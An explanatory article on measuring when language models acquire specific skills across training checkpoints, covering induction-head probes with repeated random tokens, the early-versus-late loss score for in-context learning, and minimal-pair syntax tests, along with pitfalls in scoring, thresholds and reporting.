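# Diagnostic Datasets for Tracking Known Skills Across Language Model Checkpoints

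## What a targeted probe measures and what counts as a skill's onset

A targeted probe is a small dataset with a scoring rule, designed to measure one specific skill of a language model. Researchers run these probes on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training, to find out when the model acquired the skill. The skill's onset is the point in training at which the score first leaves its baseline or crosses a stated threshold. One of the three best-known probes uses repeated random tokens to detect a copying mechanism called the induction head, another compares a model's loss early and late in a text, and the third uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar.

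### Tokens, loss and attention heads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied models that split "The Dursleys" into four tokens, ending in "leys". During pretraining, the model's only task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

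The loss at a position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token in the text has a vector (a long list of numbers), which every layer reads and adds to. Most layers contain several attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic action of a head as moving information from one token's vector to another's. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the current and earlier tokens. After "The cats near Tim", for instance, a head might put most of its attention on "cats" and move the information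 that the subject is plural to the last token's vector, which would raise the logit of "annoy" relative to "annoys".

The more often researchers save a model's weights, the more precisely they can date a skill's onset. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints for each of their small models, one every 50 training steps, but at most 15 for each of their larger ones, with the step count doubling from one to the next.

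### Why average loss and broad benchmarks hide skills

Training runs log the average loss, which falls smoothly for most of training and can hide the learning of a single skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The probability of the right token rises more than sevenfold in those cases, but the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) illustrates this effect with S-shaped curves. Each curve drops sharply, but if the drops come at different times, the average slopes gently, and the more drops there are, the harder each one is to see.

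They then looked for the buried drops. In a model trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their loss curves recovered the digit positions. Splitting those curves further, by direction of movement in weight space, also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. This bottom-up search needs no skill named in advance, so it can find skills that a top-down targeted probe would miss because nobody thought to name them.

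The same change in a model can lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others. Olsson and colleagues followed single tokens from the opening of *Harry Potter* through what they call the phase change, a short early stretch of training in which induction heads form. The "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, while the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". The net effect was large enough to cause a visible bump in the average loss, which is unusual. They note that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve.

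Many benchmarks test several skills at once, so a score doesn't show which one a model lacks. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. A model needs numerical fluency, multi-step planning and an understanding of the wording to do well on it, and a lack of any of these could explain a stalled score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61.2% defined their target as a composite of several abilities. It recommends measuring the components separately, which is roughly what a targeted probe does.

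### The three probes

One test for induction heads uses a random sequence of tokens, repeated once. The first half is unpredictable, but a model can predict the second half if it can find the earlier copy and continue it. Elhage and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest test for an induction head, because knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The probe gives each head two scores, both of which are high for an induction head. The prefix-matching score is the average attention the head gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. The copying score is how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

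The in-context learning score can be computed from ordinary text alone. It is the loss at a late position minus the loss at an early one, usually the 500th token and the 50th, averaged over many documents. A model with a loss of 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th scores −0.4, and a more negative score means more benefit from context. In Olsson and colleagues' models, this benefit grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the phase change.

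The standard material for testing syntax is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, with only one of them acceptable. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one contrast.

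All three probes measure something the model already computes, either its probabilities or its attention. Much of the literature also uses "probe" for a trained classifier, a second, smaller model that researchers fit to the hidden vectors to predict, say, whether a subject is plural. The two methods can put a skill's onset at very different checkpoints. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that on all eight of its tasks, a trained classifier could extract the right answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. The classifier's success shows that the hidden vectors contain the information, but not that the model can use it.

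A model's own preference for the correct answer is safer evidence of when it acquired a skill than a trained classifier's score, because the classifier can succeed before the model does. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks Pythia-6.9B, one of a family of open models with public checkpoints, on a task that requires choosing the right one of two names. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary". A trained classifier scored 0.928 on the model's hidden vectors at initialization, before the model had learned anything. On subject-verb agreement, the classifier also reached high accuracy well before the model's own preference for the correct verb rose.

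### Two meanings of in-context learning

The phrase "in-context learning" has two senses, and it is easy to date the onset of one and report it as the onset of the other. The in-context learning score measures one sense, in which loss falls at later positions because the model has more text to predict from. This is a property of prediction in general. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that it follows from the training objective, because training text comes from many kinds of source and each further token helps the model narrow down which kind it is reading.

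The other, more common sense is few-shot learning. The prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as country names with their capitals, and then a new country. Few-shot accuracy is how often the model completes the new item correctly. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged both senses and chose the loss-based one because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they noted that it fails to isolate specific behaviors.

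Losses and few-shot answers depend on different parts of the model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated (disabled) selected heads in 12 models. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task in the prompt. The loss difference depended more on induction heads, at least in models above 345 million parameters, and the gap narrowed as models grew.

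Few-shot accuracy and the loss-based score also differ in timing. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads and kept rising through the rest of training, whereas in Olsson and colleagues' models the loss-based score stayed roughly flat after the phase change. Anyone who took that plateau to mean in-context learning was complete would miss most of the growth in few-shot ability.

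### The copying rule and why it takes two heads

Induction heads implement a rule that researchers write as [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. When token A appears again, they predict the token B that followed it earlier. The rule applies to any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so researchers can test it with random tokens.

In Elhage and colleagues' account, two heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley" after the second "Mrs" in "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", treating each word as one token. In the earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the current vector, so the vector at "Dursley" now includes a record that "Mrs" came just before. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" compares the current token with these records, attends to the match at "Dursley",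 and raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next token.

A single layer cannot do this efficiently, because its heads work in parallel and none can use another's output. With only one layer, the vector the heads read at "Dursley" encodes the word and its position but not the word before it. A head could still learn from the training data that "Dursley" often follows "Mrs", but that does not help on random tokens.

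Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They measure a transformer's size as the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of numerical precision. To solve the task, a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The proof relies on the fact that one layer has to add up all the candidate answers with nothing to mark which of them followed the repeated token, and a sum with too few bits cannot preserve every candidate.

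The two-head arrangement is the simplest circuit for the rule, but others exist. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a version in which the earlier head passes along the position of the previous A, and the later head attends to the next position. Because working out a circuit from the weights is much more complicated in large models, they defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. A high score on that probe shows that a head copies in this way, but doesn't show which circuit produces the copying.

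### Three tests for a probe

A claim about a skill's onset has to pass three tests. The probe's score must change when the model learns that skill, and it must not change when the model learns something else. A probe that passes these two tests isolates the skill. The third test is that the onset date should not depend on arbitrary measurement choices.

A probe's score should move with the skill it targets and stay still when other skills change. These requirements correspond to what social scientists call convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different things agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats both as central to whether a score measures what it claims to. Ordinary benchmarks do badly on discriminant validity.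 In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did. One test of social bias agreed more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

The discriminant test is even harder to apply across checkpoints, because almost every score improves during training and any two rising scores will correlate. Better evidence comes from a period of training in which the model learns some other skill while the probe's score stays flat. Olsson and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own result, that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms together.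 A jump in the in-context learning score would then mark the onset of all these mechanisms, not just induction heads.

The scoring rule is an arbitrary choice that can change when a skill seems to appear. Suppose a task's answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If accuracy per token climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, and errors are independent, the score goes from 0.03 to 0.33 to 0.77, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. Not every jump is an artifact of the scoring rule, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exam benchmarks with continuous measures in place of accuracy, and the tipping point remained. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned addition from different random starting points still fell into separate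 clusters under a continuous error score. It is sensible to compute both all-or-nothing and continuous scores, and to distrust an onset date that only one of them supports.

The threshold matters too. Liu and colleagues measured the onset of 91 simple and composite tasks across several model families, defining onset as the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy. Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score. One possible reason is that a model that never exceeds 10% accuracy reaches half its best at 5%, when it can hardly do the task.

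Even with a good score and a sensible threshold, separate onsets can look simultaneous if checkpoints are widely spaced. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a version of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, whose ability to use short and long stretches of context seemed to improve at the same time. A modified version made the same gains one after another, starting with the longest stretches. The modification may explain the difference, but so may checkpoint spacing, because the unmodified model made its gains later in training, when checkpoints were saved less often.

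## Measuring induction with repeated random tokens

The random-token test for induction heads needs no labelled data and little computation, so it suits a long series of checkpoints. But the score depends on small details of the procedure, and a high score alone doesn't show that a head copies anything.

### Building the input

Olsson and colleagues generate a sequence of 25 random tokens for each test input, excluding the most and least common tokens in the vocabulary. The input consists of a start-of-sequence token, which normally marks the beginning of a text, followed by four copies of the sequence. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed it in an earlier copy, taken over 10 inputs.

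The start token gives heads somewhere harmless to attend when they find no match. Olsson and colleagues report that without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored anomalously low. They don't explain why they trimmed the vocabulary, but very common tokens occur in many familiar phrases, and a model may have seen the rarest ones too seldom to handle them normally. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead avoid undertrained tokens by shuffling the tokens of a real document, which keeps the token frequencies of ordinary text. However, "the" may then appear several times in one copy and so have several possible successors.

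The appendix of Olsson and colleagues' paper could mislead anyone who reimplements the score. It describes the targets as the tokens that "preceded" the same token in earlier copies, which is the wrong position if taken literally. In the paper's main definition, the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, and the formulas in later papers match that definition.

### A worked example

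In this example, the four tokens "lamp", "river", "seven" and "blue" appear twice in the same order after a start token at position 0. The first copy fills positions 1 to 4 and the second fills positions 5 to 8. The token at position 5 is "lamp". It first appeared at position 1, followed by "river" at position 2, so an induction head should attend from position 5 to position 2. The table gives the target for each token in the second copy, with invented attention weights for one head.

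| Current position | Current token | Target position | Token at the target | Attention to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 2 | river | 0.90 |
| 6 | river | 3 | seven | 0.80 |
| 7 | seven | 4 | blue | 0.85 |
| 8 | blue | 5 | lamp | 0.65 |

The head's score on this input is the average of the four weights, 0.80. The score excludes the first copy because nothing in it has repeated yet. A head that attended from position 5 to position 1, the earlier "lamp", would get no credit for it, because it would have found the repetition without finding the token that should come next.

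In the last row, the token after the first "blue" is the "lamp" that begins the second copy. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) includes this final position in its formula. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out, which would raise the score in this example to 0.85. The choice hardly affects the score when each copy has 50 tokens.

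For two copies of N tokens each, Aoyama and colleagues' formula is:

prefix-matching score = (1/N) × the sum of a(i, i − N + 1) for i from N + 1 to 2N

Here a(i, j) is the attention that the head gives to position j when the current position is i. The target is always N − 1 positions back, so in the example a head that always attended three positions back would get a perfect score without matching any tokens. Varying N from one input to the next reveals such a head, because its score falls sharply when the distance changes.

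The score also doesn't show how much of the earlier text a head matches. From position 6 onward, the current token and the one before it both match the first copy, so a head that needs two matching tokens scores nearly as well as a head that needs only one. Both kinds of head exist. In a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of induction heads in two-layer models with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the increase in loss from ablating the head. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

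A single repeated token also gives a model much weaker evidence that the text is repeating than a long repeated passage does. Bajaj and colleagues tested eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. Five models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. The base version of Mistral-7B favored the repeated word itself, and the two Llama-3.1-8B models showed only a slight rise in the probability of the correct word.

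### Chance level and the two common recipes

A head with no preference would spread its attention evenly over all the positions so far. In a 100-token input made of two 50-token copies, such a head gives the target 1/51 of its attention (0.020) at the start of the second copy and 1/100 (0.010) at the end, with an average of about 0.014. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) reports a chance level of about 0.011 and best-head scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small models, so a mature induction head is easy to tell from chance.

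Measuring induction is much harder with very short inputs. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models on contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, where a head can put a lot of attention on the right token by chance. Based on simulations of random attention, a head needed a score of 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16 to count as above random at the 1% level. None of these models reached the threshold, although some had raw scores that would have looked respectable for a longer input.

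Olsson and colleagues' original recipe uses 10 inputs, each with four copies of a random 25-token sequence. A common later recipe, which Yin and Steinhardt ran with the open-source library TransformerLens, uses 1,000 inputs, each with two copies of a 50-token sequence. Inputs in both recipes are about 100 tokens long, but the original gives 750 repeated tokens to score in total and the later one gives 50,000. The extra precision is unnecessary for a head that scores 0.95, but it helps around the onset of induction, when a researcher wants to know whether a head at 0.03 has risen above its baseline.

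Scores from the two recipes may not be comparable. With two copies, each repeated token has one target, so a perfect head scores 1. With four copies, a token in the last copy has three targets, and the head must divide its attention among them. If the researcher averages over every target separately, as the description in the appendix implies, even a perfect head cannot score above 0.5. Summing each token's attention weights across its targets before averaging restores the maximum of 1. A threshold taken from one paper can therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another paper's code.

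### The copying score and logit attribution

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not how the attended token affects the head's output. To measure this, Olsson and colleagues compute the copying score on a separate sequence of 25 random tokens. They calculate what the head adds to the current token's vector and convert it directly into logit changes, ignoring effects through later layers. They then subtract the average change and set negative values to zero.

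Next, Olsson and colleagues compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sample. They give the range of the resulting ratio as 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one. They then rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1, so a ratio of 0.4 becomes a copying score of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.25 becomes 0.

In small attention-only models, where a head's behavior can be calculated from its weights, the copying score correlated well with a measure of whether those weights raise the logit of the token the head attends to. The prefix-matching score correlated well with a measure of whether the weights direct attention to positions where the previous-token information supplied by earlier heads matches the current token. These results support using the scores in place of analyzing the weights, though the comparison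 was possible only in small models.

Olsson and colleagues also score each head on ordinary text for previous-token attention, the average attention weight from each token to the one just before it. Tracking this score across checkpoints shows whether previous-token heads had formed before prefix matching began to rise.

Logit attribution, which Aoyama and colleagues use, is similar to the copying score. It measures how much a head's output raises the logit of the token that should come next in the repeated sequence, relative to the other tokens in that sequence. To do well on this measure, a head generally has to find the correct token and raise its logit, whereas a head can get a high copying score by raising the logit of whichever token it attends to, even if that token is wrong for induction. Both measures count only a head's direct effect on the logits, so they would miss a head that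 works through later layers.

### Recall by the whole model

Head scores describe parts of a model. To test whether the whole model can continue a repeated sequence, Aoyama and colleagues measure recall in two ways. Recall accuracy is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model ranks first among all possible next tokens. Mean rank is the correct token's average position in the model's ranking, where 1 is best.

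Mean rank and recall accuracy can lead to very different conclusions about the same checkpoint. Suppose the second copy has five tokens, and the model ranks the correct one 2nd, 3rd, 2nd, 5th and 3rd. The mean rank is 3, which is excellent in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, where random guessing would average about 25,000. But the recall accuracy is zero, because the model never ranks the correct token first.

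Aoyama and colleagues plotted the best prefix-matching score, the best logit attribution and both recall measures over one training run of a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, but recall accuracy rose slightly later than the others because, as in the example, it increases only when the correct token reaches first place. A move from 50,257th to 2nd leaves it unchanged. A researcher who dates the onset of induction by recall accuracy will tend to get a later date than one who uses attention, even on the same run.

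Mean rank shows progress earlier, but it is less specific to induction. A model that favored every token already in the context, in no particular order, would rank the correct one around 25th on a 50-token sequence, far better than 25,000th, without any induction. Its recall accuracy would be only about 2%. Models can pass through such a stage. In an experiment by Edelman and colleagues that Aoyama and colleagues describe, models trained on sequences of a few symbols first gave every symbol equal probability, then predicted from how often each symbol had appeared in the context, and only then from which symbol had followed which.

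Whether induction appears to develop can depend on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial data generated by choosing each token independently of the one before. No head in these models developed a high prefix-matching score, but the other measures showed partial induction-like behavior in some of the conditions where pairs of tokens repeated often.

Models with high head scores can also have poor recall. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sizes of Pythia. In one version of the test, the prompt contains ten random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first ten again, and the model has to produce the target. The table compares the paper's accuracy figures with Saldaña Ulloa's prefix-matching scores for the same model sizes.

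| Model | Best prefix-matching score (Saldaña Ulloa) | Recall accuracy (Niu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 4.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 51.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 99.3% |

The smallest model has a head that puts 87% of its attention in the right place, but the model rarely produces the right token. The two papers used different inputs, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is too large to treat a strong head as proof that a model can copy. The smaller models may write too weak a signal to the logits, or other components may outweigh it.

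### What random tokens rule out, and the problem of rare ones

A model can continue a repeated passage of real text without using induction if it has memorized the passage. Olsson and colleagues also wanted to exclude simpler copying heads, which attend to any earlier token that would plausibly fit next, whether or not it followed the current token before. With random tokens, no continuation is more plausible than another, and the exact sequence almost certainly never occurred in training. Memorized text therefore cannot explain the near-perfect accuracy that Niu and colleagues found in every Pythia model above 400 million parameters.

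Accuracy still depends on which random tokens the researcher chooses. Niu and colleagues sampled tokens from different parts of the vocabulary list. They used a token's place on the list as a rough guide to its frequency, because the usual method for building a vocabulary adds common strings first. Accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer. The correlation between place on the list and accuracy was about −0.70 in the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 in the one with 12 billion, and it was statistically significant at every size.

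Niu and colleagues conclude that this refutes Olsson and colleagues' statement that the induction rule applies whatever the two tokens are. The evidence that the heads are limited is weaker than the evidence that the models are, because recall accuracy depends on everything between the input and the final ranking. A model may have a poor vector for a rare token, which would make the token hard to match or produce even if the head's rule were general. Measuring prefix matching separately for common and rare tokens would help tell these explanations apart. Olsson and colleagues allowed that some induction heads may specialize in certain kinds of tokens.

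Under either explanation, the checkpoint at which induction first appears depends on the tokens used to test it. In Pythia-12B, recall was close to zero on all tokens up to step 512, with occasional success (under 1%) on the most common ones. By step 1,000 the model could copy some sequences, and it did much better on common tokens than on rare ones. The gap narrowed between steps 2,000 and 4,000 but never closed. Niu and colleagues saw the same ordering when they replaced accuracy with the log probability of the correct token, so the ordering is not an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring.

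A probe built from common words would thus give an earlier onset than one that sampled the whole vocabulary evenly. It is best to use the same test inputs at every checkpoint, and to score common and rare tokens separately if there is enough data. Comparing onsets between models with different vocabularies needs more care, because the same sampling rule produces different mixtures of common and rare tokens.

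### Copying whole words and meanings

Random tokens have no meaning, so the probe cannot detect heads that copy meanings. Feucht and colleagues found such heads in four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and called them concept induction heads, to distinguish them from the token induction heads that the standard probe finds. When copying "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token induction head attends to whichever piece comes next, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where models tend to store information about the whole word.

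To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues used prompts in which a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token word or name appeared twice. They took one head's output at the token just before the word's second appearance and inserted it at the same position in a prompt whose first half contained different random tokens. The concept copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of the word's second token. That token is two positions ahead, so a head that raises its probability is probably carrying information about more than the next token. For a matching token copying score, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the probability of the next token.

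Few heads ranked near the top on both the token copying score and the concept copying score. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in the fourth. In Llama-2-7B, the token copying score correlated at 0.63 with the standard prefix-matching score, and the concept copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last piece of a word. Some concept induction heads also showed prefix matching, but their scores reached only about 0.20, which most researchers would not count as induction.

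Ablation confirmed that the two sets of heads have different functions. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the top token induction heads in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a passage that it would otherwise have copied word for word. Disabling the concept induction heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect literal copying. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but less clear for disabling token induction heads in Pythia-6.9B.

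Llama-2-7B could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either set of heads could copy them on its own. This is a good reason not to replace the random tokens with a repeated list of real words, which a model could copy with its concept induction heads alone. The random-token probe is narrow, which lets it isolate literal copying.

Feucht and colleagues also tracked the heads across checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept induction heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that they began as token induction heads and later changed function. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Yin and Steinhardt describe a similar change from induction heads to function-vector heads. If one head's prefix-matching score falls late in training, the head may therefore have changed function. Recall accuracy can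 show whether the model still copies as well as before.

### Heads that find the match and suppress it

A head can attend to the right token and then make the model less likely to predict it. Olsson and colleagues found a few such heads, with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, in their models with more than 16 layers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calls them anti-induction heads and discusses them alongside other negative heads, which mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular next tokens. The paper studies one GPT-2 head most closely. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, this head attends to that token and lowers its logit.

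Attention alone would not reveal the difference. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looks at models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on a two-name task like the Mary and John example, where the wrong answer is the name that the prompt repeats. In each fully trained model, it identifies the head that most suppresses the repeated name. At the end of the prompt, the smallest model's head puts 93% of its attention on that name, and its direct effect on the name's logit is −6.22. The heads in the larger models put 34% and 53% of their attention on the name and also lower its logit. These are not prefix-matching heads, because they attend to the repeated name itself and not to the token after it, but they show that a head can attend strongly to a token while suppressing it.

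Counting induction heads by prefix matching alone would include anti-induction heads, and the error could grow during training. *Copying Before Suppression* finds that suppression develops later than copying. If anti-induction heads also develop later, a high prefix-matching score is more likely to indicate copying soon after induction first appears than at the end of training. The first rise in scores would still be a fair guide to when induction begins, but a later increase in the number of high-scoring heads might be partly due to suppressors.

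Every head with a high prefix-matching score should therefore have its copying score checked too. The copying score sets negative logit changes to zero, so a head that lowers the attended token's logit and a head that leaves it unchanged while raising others can both score near −1. To identify suppression, the researcher needs the signed change in the attended token's logit, which the same calculation produces just before the negative values are removed.

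### Reporting the best head, the mean or a count

A model may have from a few dozen to more than a thousand heads, but a plot of onset usually needs one number per checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues and Saldaña Ulloa report the best head's score. This suits a skill that a few heads carry out, as in Saldaña Ulloa's map of Pythia-160M. The maximum rises as soon as any head learns to match prefixes, but it doesn't measure how many others follow. Because it picks the highest of many noisy values, it is also slightly above the true baseline before the onset. Using more inputs reduces that bias.

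The mean over all heads can obscure the same event. Pythia-160M has 144 heads. If three of them rise to 0.95 and the rest stay at 0.014, the mean rises only from 0.014 to 0.034. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, one new strong induction head would raise the mean by less than 0.001.

Bajaj and colleagues do report means, which are surprisingly high, ranging from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral-7B. They used two copies of 1,000 common tokens, so attention spread evenly would give a score below 0.001. Their means imply that heads place, on average, about a quarter to a half of their attention on one token among more than a thousand. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that a few specialized heads perform most of the induction, and it may reflect a difference in how they processed the attention weights. The figures are still usable for comparing heads within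 that paper, but not as a benchmark for scores from other studies.

Counting the heads that score above a fixed threshold shows how widely induction has spread, which the maximum score does not. The count depends on the threshold, and Olsson and colleagues note that real heads fall on a continuum, although a clear group stands out. A reported count should therefore include the threshold and preferably results for a second one. Yin and Steinhardt instead label the top 2% of heads in each model as induction heads. This works for choosing which heads to ablate in a trained model, but not for finding when induction heads first appear, because every checkpoint has a top 2%, even the one saved before training began.

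A sensible minimum for most checkpoint studies is to record the best head's prefix-matching score, that head's copying score and the model's recall accuracy. The search for the best head has to cover every layer. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of their small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of their 24- and 40-layer models. The best head may also change between checkpoints, so a smooth curve of maximum scores can combine scores from different heads. Saving every head's scores at each checkpoint takes little space and lets researchers trace each head separately.

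## Measuring in-context learning from early and late loss

The in-context learning score measures how much a model gains from context on ordinary text, through any mechanism, whereas the random-token probe tests one kind of copying on artificial text. Researchers need only the probability the model gave each token, so they can compute the score for almost any checkpoint. But the score is the difference between early and late loss, so a change in either one can change it.

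### Computing the score

Olsson and colleagues drew 10,000 random examples of 512 tokens each and used the same examples for every checkpoint of every model. At each checkpoint they recorded the loss on every token and averaged it across the examples, position by position. If L(i) is the average loss at position i, then:

in-context learning score = L(500) − L(50)

The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token a model has usually seen enough to tell the language and the type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the example. The score therefore leaves out whatever the model gains from the first few dozen tokens.

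Each example contributes only one token at each position, so 10,000 examples give 10,000 tokens per average. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error is 0.03 nats for the average at one position and about 0.04 for the difference between two positions. An error of that size would not hide a jump of 0.25 nats, but it could hide a drift of 0.03. Averaging over 21 neighboring positions at each end would cut the error in the difference to about 0.01 nats if their losses were independent. Reusing the same examples at every checkpoint also helps, because a token that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next, so much of the error cancels when researchers compare the two.

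Papers differ on the sign of the score. Olsson and colleagues define it as late loss minus early loss, but report their main result as early minus late. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, also use late minus early. Yin and Steinhardt use early minus late and call it the token-loss difference. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, and Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, also use early minus late.

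| Paper | Early position | Late position | Score when context helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 50 | 500 | negative as defined, positive in the main result |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 50 | 500 | negative |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 500 | positive |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | 40–60 | 450–550 | positive |
| Kapl and colleagues | 40–60 | 490–510 | positive |

A drop in the score can mean opposite things, depending on the sign convention. For Hoogland and colleagues, it means that the model is starting to learn from context, while for Kapl and colleagues, a decline means that the models are gaining less from it. Below, "benefit" means the fall in loss from the early position to the late one, in nats, so a larger benefit always means that context helps more.

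Reimplementations of Aoyama and Wilcox's version should follow their description rather than their formula. The formula sums the differences over all 2,121 pairs of early and late positions but divides by 200, so implementing it literally would give a score more than ten times too large. Averaging each window separately and then subtracting gives the intended value.

### The jump during the phase change

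Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models, from one-layer transformers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In standard models with more than one layer, over 75% of the final benefit from in-context learning formed during the phase change, when the benefit rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In the one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, the benefit never grew much.

Several other measurements changed at the same time. Prefix-matching scores rose as induction heads formed, and the average loss curve showed its visible bump, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. Olsson and colleagues also measured the loss on one randomly placed token from each of the 10,000 examples, giving a list of 10,000 losses for each checkpoint. They projected these lists onto the two dimensions in which they varied most and traced each model's path through training. The multi-layer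 models' paths turned sharply during the phase change, but the one-layer models' paths did not. Because the tokens came from random positions, this turn can't result from choosing the 50th and 500th tokens.

The start and end of the phase change are less independent of the score, because Olsson and colleagues set them from the score's rate of change. It is therefore not surprising that most of the rise falls between them. The induction heads, the bump and the turn also appear in that interval, which is more informative.

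They place the phase change at 1 to 3 billion training tokens for the small models and at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion overall. These ranges barely overlap, so anyone citing one should say which models it covers.

The small models' dates are much more precise, because about 40 of their checkpoints fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The large models have about 15 checkpoints, including one at 2.15 billion tokens. In the models whose batch size stayed constant, the next is at 4.3 billion, and it is the only one between 2.5 and 5 billion. At that spacing, a sudden jump and a steady rise over 2 billion tokens would look the same. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the coincidence of two changes is weaker evidence when there are so few points.

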